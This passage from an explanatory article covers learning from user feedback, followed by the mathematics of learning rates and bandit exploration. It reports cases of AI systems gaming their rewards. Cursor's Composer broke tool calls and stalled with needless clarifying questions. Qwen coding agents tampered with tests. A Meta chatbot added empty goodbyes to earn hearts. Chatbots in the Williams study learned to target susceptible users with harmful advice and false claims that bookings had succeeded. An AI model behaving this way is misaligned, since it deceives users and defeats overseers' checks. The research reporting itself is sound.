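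Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples. Trying then never scores worse than breaking the call, as the last column shows. Showing nothing earns zero in Tab's reward, as a broken call did in Composer's before the fix, but Tab's developers intended this. A programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but a broken call leaves a Composer user without the change they asked for.

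In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. The reward function never penalised these questions, however many Composer asked. This hack was harder to spot because clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous. Jackson and colleagues say the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. They caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but they don't describe the change in detail.

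One possible fix is a small penalty for each question. With the invented rewards above, asking a question without a penalty is better than making an edit whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success. A penalty of 0.2 would lower that threshold to 40%, because an edit with a 40% chance of success has an expected reward of 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2. If the penalty were too large, the agent would again edit code without knowing what the user wants.

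Penalties of this kind also weaken as tasks get longer. In its account of Composer 2.5, Cursor notes that a single call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward of a task with hundreds of calls. Cursor now inserts a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to possible next actions. It then trains Composer towards those probabilities for that turn only.

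### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also makes hacks harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, they write, while real users who need to get something done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They say a higher reward means a better model, but on the condition that "our reward truly captures what users want".

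Both of Composer's hacks arose because that condition did not hold. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding the examples that could have recorded their annoyance. The developers discovered the problem with clarifying questions through monitoring, while the reward was still encouraging it. Real users can provide evidence of a hack, but someone has to look for it outside the reward.

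Simulated training can also be checked. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, trained coding agents by rewarding them for passing automated tests. Some agents found shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix or tampering with the tests. The team added a filter for badly specified tasks and a monitor that examined how the agent reached its answer. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

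The same paper partly supports Cursor's view. The Qwen Team describe users as the most faithful judges of a coding agent, because the agent is supposed to do what they intend, and as relatively hard to fool, because they judge it by its actual usefulness. Training on signals from user interactions improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 percentage points on one. But the team also think that optimising an imperfect measure for long enough inevitably leads to reward hacking, so they expect developers to keep rebuilding the measure as the model improves.

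A live experiment at Meta tested users' tolerance more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict which ones users of the Meta AI chatbot would mark with a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

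| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and logged messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The version with the highest weight learned to say goodbye when the user wasn't leaving, sometimes in every turn. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the most obvious hack received the most hearts, so the problem could not be detected by counting them. Han and colleagues found it by reading conversations, and their practical remedy was to use the lower weight.

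Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, so it does not show that users liked the needless goodbyes. The problem is that the goodbyes had little effect on the number of hearts. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart before the change, and a 28% increase raises that to 1.28 per thousand. The reward contained almost no information about how users felt about the other 998 or so. The experiment also tested finished models and did not feed the new reactions back into training, so users might have turned against the goodbyes over further rounds.

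### When users reward what harms them

Cursor's argument assumes that users object to bad behaviour. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined what happens when some users approve of it. They built four settings:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted approval for a harmful habit such as gambling or drug use.
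- A booking assistant used a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error.
- Users asked for advice on whether to try something risky, such as smoking.
- Users asked political questions that revealed their own views.

Language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on these labels, generated new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the process. Cursor uses the same on-policy loop, but with real users and a different training rule.

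The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. In political conversations, it agreed with even the most extreme views. This is a severe form of sycophancy, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

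In those runs, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded harm. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then mixed susceptible users with others who rated harmful advice poorly. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and give them harmful advice, while behaving properly with everyone else.

To see why such a small group can matter, suppose, again with invented numbers, that susceptible users rate a harmful reply 9 and an honest one 4, while other users rate a harmful reply 2 and an honest one 8.

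| Replies | Average rating with 2% susceptible users |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 7.92 |
| Harmful to everyone | 2.14 |
| Harmful to susceptible users only | 8.02 |

A model that couldn't tell users apart would gain from harmful replies only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible, but a model that can tell them apart gains by targeting susceptible users however few there are. This raises the average rating by only 0.1, which no one would notice on a dashboard. The selection of training examples may also have magnified the effect. Only the top sixteenth of conversations supplied positive examples, so if the conversations with susceptible users all ranked at the top, they would make up almost a third of those examples despite being only 2% of all conversations.

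In further runs with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even when the only difference in their profiles was a preference for red instead of blue. It was less accurate when the opening messages were identical and it had to judge from the conversation alone, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

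Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. With the booking assistant, the filter stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. This harm was harder for the filter to detect.

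Standard tests did not reveal the problem either. Scores on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark often barely changed after training, and in the run with 2% susceptible users there was no difference. In the therapy setting, adding safety examples improved the scores even though the harmful behaviour continued. To find the problem, a developer would have had to test the chatbot with the kinds of user it had learned to target.

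The results show what this training loop does when some users are susceptible, but they can't show how common such users are. No real people took part, and some of the settings were deliberately artificial, including the booking tool that never worked and the harmful choices that reliably left the user happy. The models were small and date from 2024. Newer ones may start with safety training that is harder to undo, but they may also be better at recognising which users are susceptible.

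Later evidence from real users matches the division between harm that users notice and harm that they don't. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They used an automated classifier to find conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements, or let it make personal decisions for them. All three types had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

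The classifier also checked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted, they often expressed regret, and the share of positive ratings was well below average. When users had come to believe something false, the share was above average. Training on these ratings would therefore discourage responses that led to regretted actions but reinforce those that led to false beliefs.

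This evidence has limits too. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell how the same users would have rated a different reply. Conversations with a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs were also rare, making up fewer than one in a thousand of a separate sample of 1.5 million. But the experiment with 2% susceptible users gives some reason to doubt that this rarity offers protection.

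A reward model can dampen the effect of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one, trained by Anthropic to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over a user's judgement. When they chose the reply it scored highest, from as many as 32, the rate of harmful replies neither rose nor fell much. Raw thumbs-up ratings might have increased that rate.

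Cursor's claim is most plausible for coding faults that show up quickly, such as code that doesn't run, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer doesn't notice a security hole and accepts the code, it earns the same reward as sound code, even if someone discovers the hole six months later.

Users can also mislead a system on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback can plant false information in a model's answers to all its users, even if the attackers can only rate its outputs.

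### Rewards that capture more than a reaction

One response is to reward something closer to the outcome that users care about. Han and colleagues chose hearts for this reason. In their data, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of a new user's messages that received a heart went with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up ratings. But they measured this link before training a model to earn hearts, so it may not hold afterwards. Users may tend to return after good conversations that end with a goodbye, but if the model adds a goodbye just to earn a heart, that gives them no reason to come back.

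Return visits would be a more direct reward, but Han and colleagues caution that such long-term outcomes are hard to predict from individual replies. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a model predicts several kinds of user behaviour over several time periods, instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviour a hack is exploiting and give that behaviour a negative value. In Meta's case, they might have penalised conversations that ended early. Someone still has to recognise the hack, but they have more kinds of behaviour to check for signs of it.

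Another option is to learn from what users finally produce. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a code completion system at Tencent Cloud. When a programmer requests a completion, the system records the text before and after the gap. It waits until the programmer has moved on, then takes whatever code now fills the gap as the correct answer. A language model trims this code to a length that would have made a reasonable suggestion, and further checks remove poor examples. The completion model then learns to produce the final code directly.

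A rejection shows the developers only that something was wrong with a suggestion, while the finished code shows what the programmer wanted instead. Using the finished code also removes the incentive behind Composer's hacks, because a broken call or a needless question doesn't resemble it. The accept rate in production rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and Dong and colleagues report that the improvement carried over to users outside the company and kept growing with more data. However, they still judged the result by acceptances. And if a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion and leaves it in place, the system will treat the fault as the correct answer.

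## Choosing how fast to forget old feedback

Old rewards become poor evidence once payoffs change, even if the team chose its reward well. A system that relies on them for too long repeats actions that no longer work, while one that drops them too soon changes course after every unlucky outcome. In the simple rule V ← V + α(r − V), the learning rate α controls how quickly the system forgets old rewards, and we can work out the drawbacks of each setting with a little algebra.

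### Steady error and recovery

Consider an action with a constant payoff, whose rewards vary around that payoff with variance σ² (the average squared deviation). Each update keeps a share 1 − α of the estimate's existing error and adds a share α of the new reward's noise. If the error has variance v before the update, it has variance (1 − α)²v + α²σ² afterwards. In the long run the two are equal, which gives

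v = σ² × α/(2 − α)

If the payoff then jumps to a new level, each update closes on average a fraction α of the remaining gap, so (1 − α)ⁿ of the original gap is left after n updates. The table applies both results to a yes/no reward that is "yes" half the time, so σ² is 0.25. The standard error is the square root of v.

| Learning rate | Standard error in steady conditions | Updates to close half of a jump | Updates to close 90% |
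|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.289 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.115 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.035 | 69 | 230 |

Cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the estimate about three times as accurate when feedback is stable, but it takes ten times as long to recover when feedback changes.

Whether an error of 0.115 matters depends on how far apart the options are. Suppose that programmers accept 60% of a coding assistant's long completions and 50% of its short ones, and that the assistant learns in every round whether each would have been accepted. It ranks the worse option first in about 27% of rounds with a rate of 0.1, and in about 2% with a rate of 0.01. But if the two acceptance percentages swap, the estimates cross after about 7 updates at the higher rate and 69 at the lower one. Overall, the higher rate does better only if swaps happen more often than about once every 300 rounds.

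A plain average of all past rewards is the same rule with a learning rate of 1/n for the nth reward, so using one is also a choice about how fast to forget. It is the most accurate method if nothing ever changes. After 1,000 yes/no rewards, its standard error is only 0.016. But if the payoff then changes suddenly, the average needs another 9,000 rewards to close 90% of the gap between the old payoff and the new one. The longer an action has worked, the longer a system that uses plain averages will keep choosing it after it stops working.

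### The best rate for a drifting payoff

Many payoffs drift instead of jumping. Suppose that between one reward and the next, the payoff moves up or down by a random amount, and let λ be the variance of these moves divided by the variance of the noise. The error in the estimate now has one part due to noise and another due to lag:

σ² × [ α/(2 − α) + λ/(α(2 − α)) ]

A higher learning rate increases the noise part and reduces the lag part. Their sum is smallest at

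α = (−λ + √(λ² + 4λ))/2

If λ is 0.01, the best constant rate is 0.095, and if λ is 1, it is 0.618. For small values of λ, the best rate is roughly √λ. A Kalman filter, an estimation method from control engineering, eventually settles on the best constant rate for such a payoff. In *Flexible learning in complex worlds*, Leimar, Quiñones and Bshary (2023) note that Kalman filters can provide optimal learning rules in some cases, provided the relative sizes of volatility and noise are known.

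A learner that misjudges this ratio can adapt too quickly or too slowly. If λ is 0.01 but the learner mistakes noise for change and uses a rate of 0.618, its average squared error is 4.4 times the minimum. If λ is 1 but the learner mistakes change for noise and uses a rate of 0.095, its error is 3.4 times the minimum.

A team can estimate the best learning rate from its logs by replaying the rewards for one action at several rates and keeping the one that best predicts each next reward. The best rate depends on how many rewards arrive per day. If traffic grows a hundredfold while payoffs drift at the same daily speed, the payoff changes far less between rewards, and the best rate falls about tenfold. The learner then averages over ten times as many rewards, which span only a tenth as many days. A busy service can therefore forget feedback after fewer days than a quiet one and still have more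 accurate estimates.

The formula doesn't fit a payoff that stays constant for months and then jumps. In that case, any fixed rate is too high most of the time and too low just after the jump.

### A memory of one outcome

A system with the shortest possible memory repeats an action after a success and switches to the other action after a failure. This strategy, called win-stay, lose-shift, amounts to a learning rate of 1 because only the latest reward counts.

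Suppose one option succeeds 80% of the time and the other 20%. The strategy leaves the better option after 20% of tries and the worse one after 80%, so it spends 80% of rounds on the better one. It therefore succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of rounds, compared with 80% for always choosing the better option and 50% for choosing at random. In return, it recovers quickly if the success rates swap, leaving the newly worse option after 1.25 tries on average.

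That speed makes up for the mistakes win-stay, lose-shift makes in calm periods only when changes are frequent. Another system might make no mistakes in calm periods but stick with the old option for ten rounds after every swap. Win-stay, lose-shift does better than that system if swaps come less than about 47 rounds apart.

The strategy also works well only when failures are informative. With no noise, as in the help desk example, switching after one failure is right. But if users accept 30% of one kind of suggestion and 20% of another, the strategy averages 0.253 accepted suggestions per round, barely more than the 0.25 from choosing at random. Most suggestions fail even when the system has chosen the better kind, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of which kind is better.

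Waiting for several failures in a row makes the strategy much steadier. For the options that succeed 80% and 20% of the time, the average numbers of tries are:

| Failures in a row before switching | Tries before leaving the good option by mistake | Tries before leaving an option that has gone bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 155 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 10.3 |

Waiting for three failures in a row before switching, instead of one, makes mistaken switches about 30 times as rare and adds fewer than four tries, on average, to the time it takes to switch after a change. Waiting helps less when feedback is noisier. If the good option succeeds 60% of the time and the bad one 40%, a system that waits for three failures switches away from the good option by mistake every 24 tries on average, and takes an average of 9 tries to leave the bad one.

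### Windows, discounts and restarts

Algorithms that choose among several options with changing payoffs mostly forget in one of three ways. A sliding window averages only the rewards from the last τ rounds. Each round, discounting multiplies the weight of every old reward by a number γ slightly below 1, as the simple rule does with 1 − α. Restarting erases everything at fixed intervals.

For an action chosen in every round, a window of 19 rewards gives an estimate as noisy as a learning rate of 0.1 does. Once 19 rewards have arrived after a jump, the window contains nothing from before it, but the learning-rate estimate still has 13.5% of its weight on older evidence. Discounting needs less storage because it keeps only running totals, while a window has to keep every recent action and reward.

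Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions of the standard UCB ("upper confidence bound") method that forget old feedback. Kocsis and Szepesvári had proposed the discounted version in 2006, and Garivier and Moulines introduced the sliding-window version. UCB adds a bonus to each option's average reward, with larger bonuses for options with less evidence, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the forgetting versions, evidence about a neglected option fades, so its bonus grows until the algorithm tries it again. The coding assistant that abandoned long completions had no such mechanism, and its estimate for them stayed at 0.435 indefinitely.

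The guarantees that Garivier and Moulines proved cover payoffs that stay constant between abrupt changes. If there are Υ changes in T rounds and the team knows both numbers in advance, it can set the window so that the number of wrong choices grows no faster than √(ΥT log T). Discounting does almost as well, with log T in place of its square root. If changes keep coming at a steady rate r per round, the formula for rewards between 0 and 1 gives a window of

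τ = 2√(log(1/r)/r)

The window is about 166 rounds for one change per 1,000 rounds and about 607 for one per 10,000. It grows much more slowly than the gap between changes, because a longer window also prolongs the errors after each change. If changes continue at a steady rate, the guarantee allows a constant share of wrong choices forever, however well the team sets the window.

Besbes and colleagues measure the total size of the changes instead of counting them. In each round, they take the largest move in any option's payoff, and they add these up to get a total V. For example, a payoff that falls from 0.8 to 0.2 contributes 0.6, whether it falls at once or over a year. Their algorithm chooses options at random, favouring those that have paid well, and restarts from equal odds every Δ rounds, where K is the number of options and

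Δ = (K log K)^(1/3) × (T/V)^(2/3)

With two options and a million rounds, the algorithm restarts about every 5,400 rounds if V is 3 and about every 1,150 if V is 30. With this schedule, its worst-case regret is of order (VK log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). No algorithm can achieve a lower order than (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so restarting is close to the best possible.

The proof of this limit also shows that the hardest environments are divided into stretches of n rounds. In each stretch, one randomly chosen option is better than the rest by about 1/√n. That advantage is too small to identify reliably in n rounds, so any learner loses about √n per stretch, or T/√n in total. Shorter stretches increase the loss but require more and larger changes. With V fixed, the shortest possible stretches last about T^(2/3) rounds, so the total loss is also about T^(2/3). Many small changes can therefore cause more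 loss than a few big ones, which a learner can notice.

The choice of method seems to matter less than how much it forgets. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, studied three versions of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which use periodic resets, a sliding window or discounting. They proved that when the total change in expected rewards is limited, all three achieve the best possible growth rate of worst-case regret. But these results ignore constant factors, so they don't show which method will earn the most reward in a particular product over the next month.

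They also require a team to know V or the number of changes in advance. One solution is to learn the window length too. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) tests an algorithm called BOB, which tries different window lengths and favours those that have earned more reward. In a simulation where the total amount of change was unknown, BOB's regret was much smaller than an ordinary sliding window's.

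### The price of doing well when nothing changes

A team might hope for an algorithm that loses almost nothing in calm periods and also recovers quickly from any change. Garivier and Moulines proved that this is impossible when a system sees only the results of the options it chooses. Let R be a system's regret over T rounds in a stable world. Outside some extreme cases, there is another world, identical except that an inferior option becomes the best for one stretch, in which the system's regret is at least

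C × T/R

where C depends on the payoffs. Taking C as 1 for illustration, consider a system with a regret of only 14 over a million stable rounds, about what log T would give. Some change will cost it at least 71,000. If it accepts a regret of 1,000 in the stable world, the bound for the changed world falls to 1,000 as well.

A system with little regret in a stable world hardly ever tries inferior options, so it can be slow to detect when one improves. If it tries an option 14 times in a million rounds, that option can become the best for tens of thousands of rounds before the system tries it again. This limit doesn't apply if the system can see what rewards the other options would have given. For instance, a navigation company that receives traffic data from every road can find out whether a slow road has improved without sending drivers down it.

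A simulation by Garivier and Moulines shows the problem in ordinary UCB, which averages all its past feedback. Over 10,000 rounds, option 1 succeeded 50% of the time and option 2 succeeded 30%. Option 3 succeeded 40% of the time, except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when its success rate was 90%. UCB detected the rise quickly because it had little data on option 3 and so gave that option a large bonus. After option 3 fell back to 40%, UCB took a very long time to return to option 1.

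UCB was slow to leave option 3 because its long success with that option kept the average high. If UCB had chosen option 3 in all 2,000 good rounds, the average would have needed 8,000 more tries at 40% to fall to 50%, and only 5,000 rounds remained. The bonuses shorten the wait somewhat. The versions with discounting and a sliding window lost much less time after the changes, although Garivier and Moulines had tuned them for the length of the simulation and the number of changes.

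### Learning rates that adjust themselves

No constant learning rate suits both stable and changing conditions, so some algorithms adjust the rate as they learn. Autostep, for example, raises the rate when successive corrections to an estimate point in the same direction, a sign that the estimate is lagging. It lowers it when corrections alternate in direction, a sign that the estimate is overshooting. This helps distinguish change from noise, because change makes successive outcomes resemble each other.

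Leimar and colleagues compared Autostep's flexible learning rates with a fixed rate of 0.04 in simulations of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off "client" fish. In each trial, the learner chose between two clients, using features such as size and colour to estimate how much food each offered. It met two kinds of client for 1,000 trials and then ten kinds for another 1,000. Over the first 250 trials after the change, the learner using Autostep lost 7.5% of the available reward and the one with a fixed rate lost 11.0%. Over the first 500, the losses were 4.1% and 6.6%.

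The gain was moderate. A learner that kept judging clients by size alone, as it had before the change, would have lost about 22% of the reward in every trial. Learning about the new features at all therefore mattered more than adjusting how fast to learn. The simulation compared Autostep with only one fixed rate, so a higher fixed rate might have narrowed the gap.

Flexible rates also helped when the same change kept coming back. In another simulation, only one of two options earned a reward, and the rewarded option switched every 100 trials, for three reversals in total. The flexible learning rates rose with each reversal, so the learner recovered faster each time. But when Leimar and colleagues replaced the options with a new pair every 100 trials, the learner didn't improve from one pair to the next, because Autostep keeps a separate rate for each feature and the rates for new features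 started from scratch. A system built this way may get better at handling a familiar kind of disruption but not a new one.

A more drastic method is to keep a long memory until a statistical test detects a change. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces and Reward Functions* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes an algorithm called MORPHIN that does this. After each episode (one complete attempt at a task), MORPHIN compares the total reward with the running average and adds the difference to a tally. When the tally passes a threshold, it starts exploring at the maximum rate again. It keeps its existing estimates, so it doesn't have to relearn the ones that are still correct.

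MORPHIN also adjusts the learning rate after each step according to the size of the error in its prediction:

α* = α + (α_max − α)/(1 + e^(k − |error|))

With k set to 5, the rate stays near its base value while predictions are accurate and rises halfway to its maximum when the error reaches 5.

The main test used a 9 × 9 grid in which the goal moved between opposite corners every 300 episodes. Over 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN needed about 23,300 steps, compared with about 40,700 for a standard learner with a fixed rate of 0.1. MORPHIN settled on a good route within about 136 to 175 episodes of each of the first three moves. The standard learner took 256 episodes after the first move and failed to settle in time after the next two. MORPHIN also kept high estimates for the routes to both corners, while the standard learner kept them only for the latest route.

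The standard learner was a weak baseline, because its exploration faded early and never restarted. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from exploring again and how much from the learning rate, or whether discounting would have done as well. The learning-rate rule may also work less well with noisy rewards. It responds to the size of a single error, so one unusual outcome raises the rate just as a real change would. This was hardly a problem in the grid, where reaching the goal always earned 100.

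In a simulated road junction, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly, but missed a decrease at episode 8,000 because the new rewards lay within the range it had already seen. The miss did little harm because lighter traffic improved the results anyway. But if a system keeps choosing the same action, a test based only on total reward can't detect a change that makes another action better without making the current one worse.

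### When repetition causes the change

All these methods treat a fall in payoff as a reason to give old evidence less weight. That is the wrong response if the payoff fell because the system kept repeating an action and will recover once the system stops taking that action for a while.

The language-learning app Duolingo faced this problem with its daily practice reminders. It chooses each reminder from a pool of prewritten messages and counts it as a success if the learner completes a lesson. According to Duolingo's *Hi, it's Duo*, the company used to choose messages at random and wanted an algorithm that would learn which ones worked best. Its engineers first analysed about 200 million reminders sent over 34 days.

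Some messages go only to certain learners, so comparing all the messages directly would be unfair. A message about a streak of daily practice, for example, may reach people who would have done a lesson anyway. The engineers therefore compared each message only with others sent to the same type of learner. They found that the best message varied by language. "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese but usually wasn't the best choice for those learning English.

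The data also confirmed that a message works better when a learner hasn't seen it before, and that this advantage fades. An ordinary learning algorithm finds the best message and keeps sending it, which makes it less effective.

Faster forgetting can make matters worse. In an invented example, message A leads 10% of learners to do a lesson if they didn't get that message the day before and 4% if they did. For message B, the figures are 8% and 3%. A system with a learning rate of 1 starts with estimates of 10% and 8% and always sends the message with the higher estimate. It has so many learners that noise doesn't matter.

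| Day | Message | Result | Estimate for A afterwards | Estimate for B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | A | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | B | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| 4 | B | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| 5 | A | 10% | 10% | 3% |
| 6 | A | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 7 and after | A | 4% | 4% | 3% |

The system ends up sending A every day for a 4% result, though alternating the messages would average 9%. Its estimate for B comes from a day when B was worn out, and B has been recovering since. Occasionally trying B would reveal the recovery, but the system would then repeat B until B wore out again.

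The system can solve this by learning how well each message works when rested and subtracting a penalty that depends on how recently the learner saw it. The rested payoffs in the example never change, so the apparent volatility disappears and a low learning rate works well. Duolingo's algorithm similarly demotes messages that a learner has seen recently. Its engineers based this demotion on the forgetting curve the company already used to predict how well learners remember words.

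Yancey and Settles (2020), in *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, report that the new system increased daily active users by 0.5% and retention of new users by 2% over a strong baseline. These are the company's own figures, and they combine the effects of learning which messages work and spacing them out, so they don't show how much the recency penalty contributed. In the title, "sleeping" refers to messages that aren't available on a given day, such as one written for Mondays, and "recovering" refers to messages whose payoff returns after they go unused for a while.

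For this kind of change, *Dynamic Planning and Learning under Recovering Rewards* proposes schedules that repeat each option at regular intervals, with a learning version whose regret grows at about √T. This is slower than the T^(2/3) growth for unrestricted change, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because the √T regret is measured against a fixed fraction of the best possible result.

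Instagram uses a similar correction for notifications that only resemble each other. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) explains that models trained to earn clicks can send too many notifications about the same friend or feature. People may then find notifications spammy and turn them off. Meta now multiplies each candidate notification's score by 1 − w for every respect in which it is too similar to a recent one, such as its author or type, where the weight w sets the strength of the penalty.

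With invented weights of 0.3 for the same author and 0.2 for the same feature, a candidate's score of 0.10 drops to 0.10 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.056, so a fresh candidate with a score of 0.06 would beat it. Meta reports significantly fewer notifications per day and a higher click rate, but gives no figures. As with Cursor Tab's accept rate, a higher click rate on fewer notifications doesn't necessarily mean more clicks.

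A team can often tell from its logs whether repetition or an outside change made a message less effective. If the message still works on people who haven't seen it for a month, repetition caused the decline, and the system should pause the message but keep its old results. If it now fails with those people too, something else has changed, and the system should give the old results less weight.

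## Trying other options often enough to notice a change

A system that forgets old feedback at the right speed can still miss a change, because it usually gets feedback only on the options it chooses. If its main option gets worse, its rewards fall and it tries others, but an improvement in an option it neglects doesn't affect its rewards.

### What it costs to find out

Suppose that option A succeeds 70% of the time and option B 30%, and that a system with a learning rate of 0.1 has estimated both correctly. B's success rate then rises to 90%. A system that always takes the option with the higher estimate keeps choosing A, and averages 0.2 fewer successes per step than it would with B. It would switch to B only if its estimate for A fell below 0.3, which takes nine failures in a row or a longer run of results nearly as bad. The probability that A fails nine times in a row is about 1 in 50,000.

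The simplest remedy is to choose at random in a fixed share of steps. If that share is 5%, the system tries B on average once in 40 steps, because half of the random choices fall on A. After n tries, the estimate for B is on average 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ, which first exceeds 0.7 at n = 11. The system therefore takes about 440 steps to switch and loses about 86 units of reward in the meantime.

Before the change, each try of B also reduced the system's reward by 0.4 on average, or 0.01 per step averaged over all steps. The table compares three shares of random choices, assuming B improves after 10,000 steps without change.

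| Share of random choices | Cost over 10,000 calm steps | Steps until the switch | Loss before the switch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2,200 | 438 | 458 |
| 5% | 100 | 440 | 86 | 186 |
| 20% | 400 | 110 | 20 | 420 |

For N calm steps and a random share ε, the total is roughly 0.2εN + 4.4/ε, which is smallest at ε = √(22/N). The best share is therefore 4.7% for 10,000 calm steps and 0.47% for a million. With 10,000 calm steps and a 5% share, exploring beats never exploring only if B stays good for more than about 940 steps after it improves.

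The system can switch sooner without exploring more. A learning rate of 0.1 may suit A, which it tries almost every step, but B's payoff may have changed in the roughly 40 steps since the last try, so a new result should count for more. If the rate is 0.5 for options the system has not tried recently, it needs two tries of B on average and switches after about 80 steps. Two lucky results will occasionally make it switch by mistake, which takes about three more tries to undo if the rate returns to 0.1 once the system uses B regularly.

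With many options, the system also has to decide which ones to try. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, point out that purely random exploration picks the worst option as often as the second best. They prefer a rule called softmax, which chooses option i with a probability proportional to

e^(10qᵢ/τ)

where qᵢ is the option's estimated payoff and a higher τ means more exploration. With estimates of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7 and τ at 0.5, softmax picks the middle option 79% of the time and each of the others 11%.

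Softmax explores mostly the options whose estimates are close to the highest, which is efficient if one of them is likely to become the best. It's a poor way to notice that an option with a low estimate has become the best. In the example with A and B, the estimates are 0.4 apart, so softmax with the same τ would try B only about once in 3,000 steps.

### When showing nothing is the safe choice

Cursor Tab's reward is exactly zero when it shows no suggestion, so we can construct an extreme case. The case below is an illustration, not a reported failure.

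Suppose that programmers accept suggested comments only 10% of the time. With Jain's simplified rewards, suggesting a comment earns −0.15 on average, so the model learns to show nothing instead. A year later, many companies start requiring comments, and programmers would now accept 60% of them, for an average reward of 0.35. The model keeps showing nothing and earning zero. In the previous example, a long enough run of failures with A could have sent the system back to B. Here, showing nothing never fails, so no run of failures can lead the model to try suggesting comments again.

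A large number of requests helps less than one might expect. If the model shows the comment with probability p, the average policy-gradient update to its preference for showing it is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (0.35 − 0)

The first factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.0001 at p = 0.0001, so the push towards showing comments is 2,500 times weaker at the lower value, even though the comments are just as welcome. A service with millions of requests would still collect some acceptances, but each update would barely change the model's behaviour until p had risen.

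The team could make the model show a small random share of the suggestions it would otherwise withhold. This would interrupt programmers more often, but it would keep the team informed about whether they accept those suggestions. The team could also have the model generate some of these suggestions without showing them, then check whether the programmer typed something similar. The programmer's final code, which Tencent Cloud's system also learns from, is available whether or not the editor showed a suggestion. However, this check would miss comments that programmers would accept but wouldn't bother to type, so it can't fully replace showing them suggestions.

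### How early bad luck becomes a lasting belief

A system can also give up on a good option even when no payoff has changed. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones too. Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that a learner corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates if it pursues options with good estimates and avoids those with bad ones.

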